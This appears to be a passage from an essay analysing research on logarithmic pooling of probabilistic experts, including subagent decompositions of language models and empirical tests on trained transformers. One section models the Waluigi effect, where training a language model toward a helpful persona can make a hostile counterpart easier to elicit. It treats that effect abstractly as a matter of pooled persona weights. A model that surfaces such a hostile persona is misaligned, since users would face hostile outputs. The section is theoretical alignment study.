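Lee and colleagues prove that with at least three outcomes, such groups exist for any number of experts and any weights short of dictatorship. In their construction, each expert assigns a small probability ε to its own private outcome, far less to the other experts' private outcomes, and nearly all the rest to one shared outcome. Each expert's benefit is of order ε log(1/ε) and its losses are at most of order ε, so the benefit exceeds the losses when ε is small enough. This construction needs one more outcome than there are experts. With fewer outcomes, several experts can hold the same distribution, because identical experts gain equally.

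However, the experts can't be nearly identical to the pool. Suppose we fix the pool and make each expert a slight variation of it. The variations must cancel in the weighted average of the log probabilities, so the gains also cancel to first order. If one expert gains, another loses, unless every gain is zero to first order.

For some groups of experts, no choice of weights or pooling rule lets every expert gain. Suppose each of three experts assigns probability 0.8 to a different outcome and 0.1 to each of the other two. An expert's expected welfare then depends only on the probability the pool gives to that expert's favorite outcome, and the expert gains only if this probability exceeds 0.8. At most one outcome can have a probability that high, so at least two experts lose. Lee and colleagues give a longer proof in which the experts' peaks may have to become sharper as the weights approach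 a dictatorship. The argument above requires only peaks above 0.5 and covers all weights at once.

### Splitting an expert into parts

Lee and colleagues ask whether an expert's gain from being pooled extends to the expert's parts. They introduce the question by comparison with a person who fits well into a productive group but may have a desire to sleep that does not fit.

A split of an expert with distribution P₁ and weight w₁ is called compatible if the parts' weights add up to w₁ and the parts, pooled logarithmically in proportion to those weights, give P₁. The whole pool then stays the same, because the parts' factors multiply to P₁(y)^w₁, apart from a constant that normalization removes. If the parts are exact copies of the original expert, each also has the same gain as the original.

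Parts that differ can do much worse. We can split expert 1 from the last example into two equally weighted parts by dividing its first probability by ten in part A, multiplying it by ten in part B, and rescaling both.

| | Distribution | Welfare alone | Welfare in the pool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | (0.700, 0.299, 0.001) | −0.618 | −0.531 | 0.087 |
| Part A | (0.189, 0.808, 0.003) | −0.503 | −1.731 | −1.228 |
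| Part B | (0.959, 0.041, 0.0001) | −0.172 | −0.325 | −0.152 |

Part A gives the highest probability to the second outcome, which the pool almost excludes. Part B gives the highest probability to the same outcome as the pool, but its probability is already higher than the pool's. Both parts lose from pooling, although the expert they make up gains and the pool hasn't changed. Whether a group benefits all its members therefore depends on how we divide it into members.

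### The Waluigi effect

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model toward a desirable trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit. They treat the helpful persona, "Luigi", and its hostile counterpart, "Waluigi", as members of a logarithmic pool.

Suppose Luigi assigns log-odds of 2 to a helpful reply, Waluigi assigns −2 and a neutral persona assigns 0. The pool's log-odds are 2(w_L − w_W), where w_L and w_W are the weights of Luigi and Waluigi. If training raises w_L by 0.1 but the pool has to stay the same, w_W must also rise by 0.1, and the neutral persona loses 0.2. The theorem generalizes this to pools that may change slightly. If Luigi's weight rises by more than the permitted change allows, either an opposing persona gains weight or a persona aligned with Luigi loses some.

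This argument depends mainly on the assumption that the pool barely changes. Training usually limits how far a model may move, but its purpose is to change the model's behavior. If the pool's log-odds are allowed to rise by 0.2 in the example, Waluigi need not gain any weight.

A second theorem shows that deliberately eliciting Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of a harmful event more, to first order, than reinforcing Luigi alone, for the same small change in the pool. In this model, training can only adjust the weights of personas that are already present, so a new persona makes new adjustments possible. This helps if the new persona is related to the harmful event in a way the existing ones are not. The comparison leaves out the effort and risk of eliciting the hostile persona.

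### Does a high probability amount to wanting?

A weather model's probability of 0.9 for a storm is a forecast, not a preference. The training objective of a language model gives no reason to read its probabilities as preferences either, because it rewards the model for giving high probability to text that people wrote, whereas the gain averages over outcomes drawn from the pool.

The two standards can disagree completely. In the case where both experts gain, suppose the first outcome really happens 70% of the time and the other two 15% each. The average log probability of the actual outcome is −1.467 for each expert, −1.158 for the logarithmic pool and −0.819 for the linear pool. The linear pool is the best forecaster, although both experts lose welfare by joining it. (These frequencies match the linear pool exactly, so they favor it.)

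Reading probabilities as preferences makes more sense for policies, but is still only partly right. A policy trained with a Kullback–Leibler penalty depends on both the reward and its reference model, so a low-reward stock phrase can still be probable because it was common in the reference model's training text.

Other work on pooled language models separates beliefs from goals. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes an experiment with three models, aligned toward helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. A model's belief is its probability for each of two candidate responses, while its reward depends on how human annotators scored them. The models repeatedly take geometric averages of one another's distributions. The theory predicts that the group will settle on the response with the highest reward, weighted by the models' influence, even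 if that response seemed improbable at first.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses probability as a practical measure of approval. It gives a language model a person's opinion, tells it to write text in line with that opinion, and measures how probable a proposed group statement is under the resulting policy. The aim is to find a statement that suits even the least satisfied person. Treating probability as approval is reasonable here because the model is instructed to follow the person's opinion. But an oddly worded statement would also have a low probability, even if the person agreed with it.

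### Is the gain more than a reward for certainty?

Lee and colleagues show that the gain equals

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P || Pᵢ)

where H is entropy. Since the divergence is never negative, an expert can gain only if the pool is more certain than the expert was. In the case where both gain, pooling lowers the entropy from 0.618 to 0.222, a benefit of 0.395, and the divergence takes back 0.308. At the other extreme, if a pool comes out uniform, every expert that was not already uniform loses.

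An expert can get this kind of benefit without any partners. If expert 1 in that case lowers its own temperature to 0.5, its distribution becomes about (0.846, 0.154, 0.000) and its expected welfare rises by 0.130, more than the 0.087 it gains from pooling. If it lowers its temperature until its entropy matches the pool's, it gains 0.211. Matching the pool's entropy this way is always at least as good for an expert as pooling, because no distribution with the same entropy gives it more welfare than its own distribution at a lower temperature. An expert that could set its own temperature would therefore not need a pool to get this gain.

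The definition compares the pool with what an expert would get if outcomes followed its own distribution. An expert inside a network can't bring that about, because it can't act alone. So the fact that it also can't lower its own temperature is no reason to rule out comparing the pool with a lower-temperature version of the expert.

The plain product makes the problem clearer, because its exponents sum to more than one. If two experts give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, their normalized product gives 0.93. Both experts gain, by 0.07 and 0.13, although no logarithmic pool can make both gain when there are only two outcomes. If the experts relied on the same forecast, the extra certainty is a mistake, but it still raises their measured welfare.

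This happens with real language models. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, pooled the log-odds of 30 pairs of models and tested them on five benchmarks. The combined confidence was too high because the models' signals were correlated. Discounting for this correlation made the confidence much more reliable without changing the predictions. Under the welfare measure, lowering the combined confidence in an answer counts as a loss for every model that thought the answer more likely than not.

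### Does the theory identify real components?

Any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability is a logarithmic pool of as many different experts as we like. Lee and colleagues prove this by choosing all but one of the experts freely and letting the last one make up the difference. For two equally weighted experts, if one is Q, the other must be

c · P(y)²/Q(y)

In the running example, expert 1's distribution, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), is thus the equally weighted pool of expert 2's distribution, (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and (0.919, 0.077, 0.004). Expert 2 is not a component of expert 1 in any ordinary sense, so we cannot infer anything about what is inside a network from the existence of a decomposition.

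Requiring every part to gain rules out many decompositions but does not single one out. If all the parts gain, we can change one part slightly and adjust another to keep the pool the same. The gains change continuously, so they all stay positive if the changes are small enough.

Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found such parts in any trained model. They describe the Waluigi analysis as a theoretical baseline and say that the parts need not be interpretable by humans or match a specific circuit or persona. Words such as "persona" are heuristic names for parts of the probability model. If a network contains parts that combine this way, the theorems constrain how those parts behave.

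In *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, Ren, Lee and Kondor measured the gain in three trained language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They divided each model's components into groups and counted a division as feasible if no group had a negative gain. Random divisions were often feasible in Llama, rarely in Pythia and never in Gemma. When they searched with a genetic algorithm, they found a feasible division in all but one of the settings they tried. After they scrambled the models' parameters, both methods found almost no feasible divisions.

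The scrambled models show that feasible divisions do not arise from the architecture alone, so the gain measures something that training produces. The gain may partly reflect the model's certainty, since scrambling may flatten its predictions, and no group can strictly gain when the pooled distribution is uniform. The result also depends on how the researcher turns components into distributions. To write the sum of the components' logits as a logarithmic pool, we must divide each contribution by its pooling weight before applying the softmax. A smaller weight therefore makes a component's distribution sharper and changes its gain, even though the network's prediction stays the same. Ren and colleagues limit their conclusions to the conventions they chose and leave open whether the gain detects subagents or a more general kind of coherence among the parts of a trained network.
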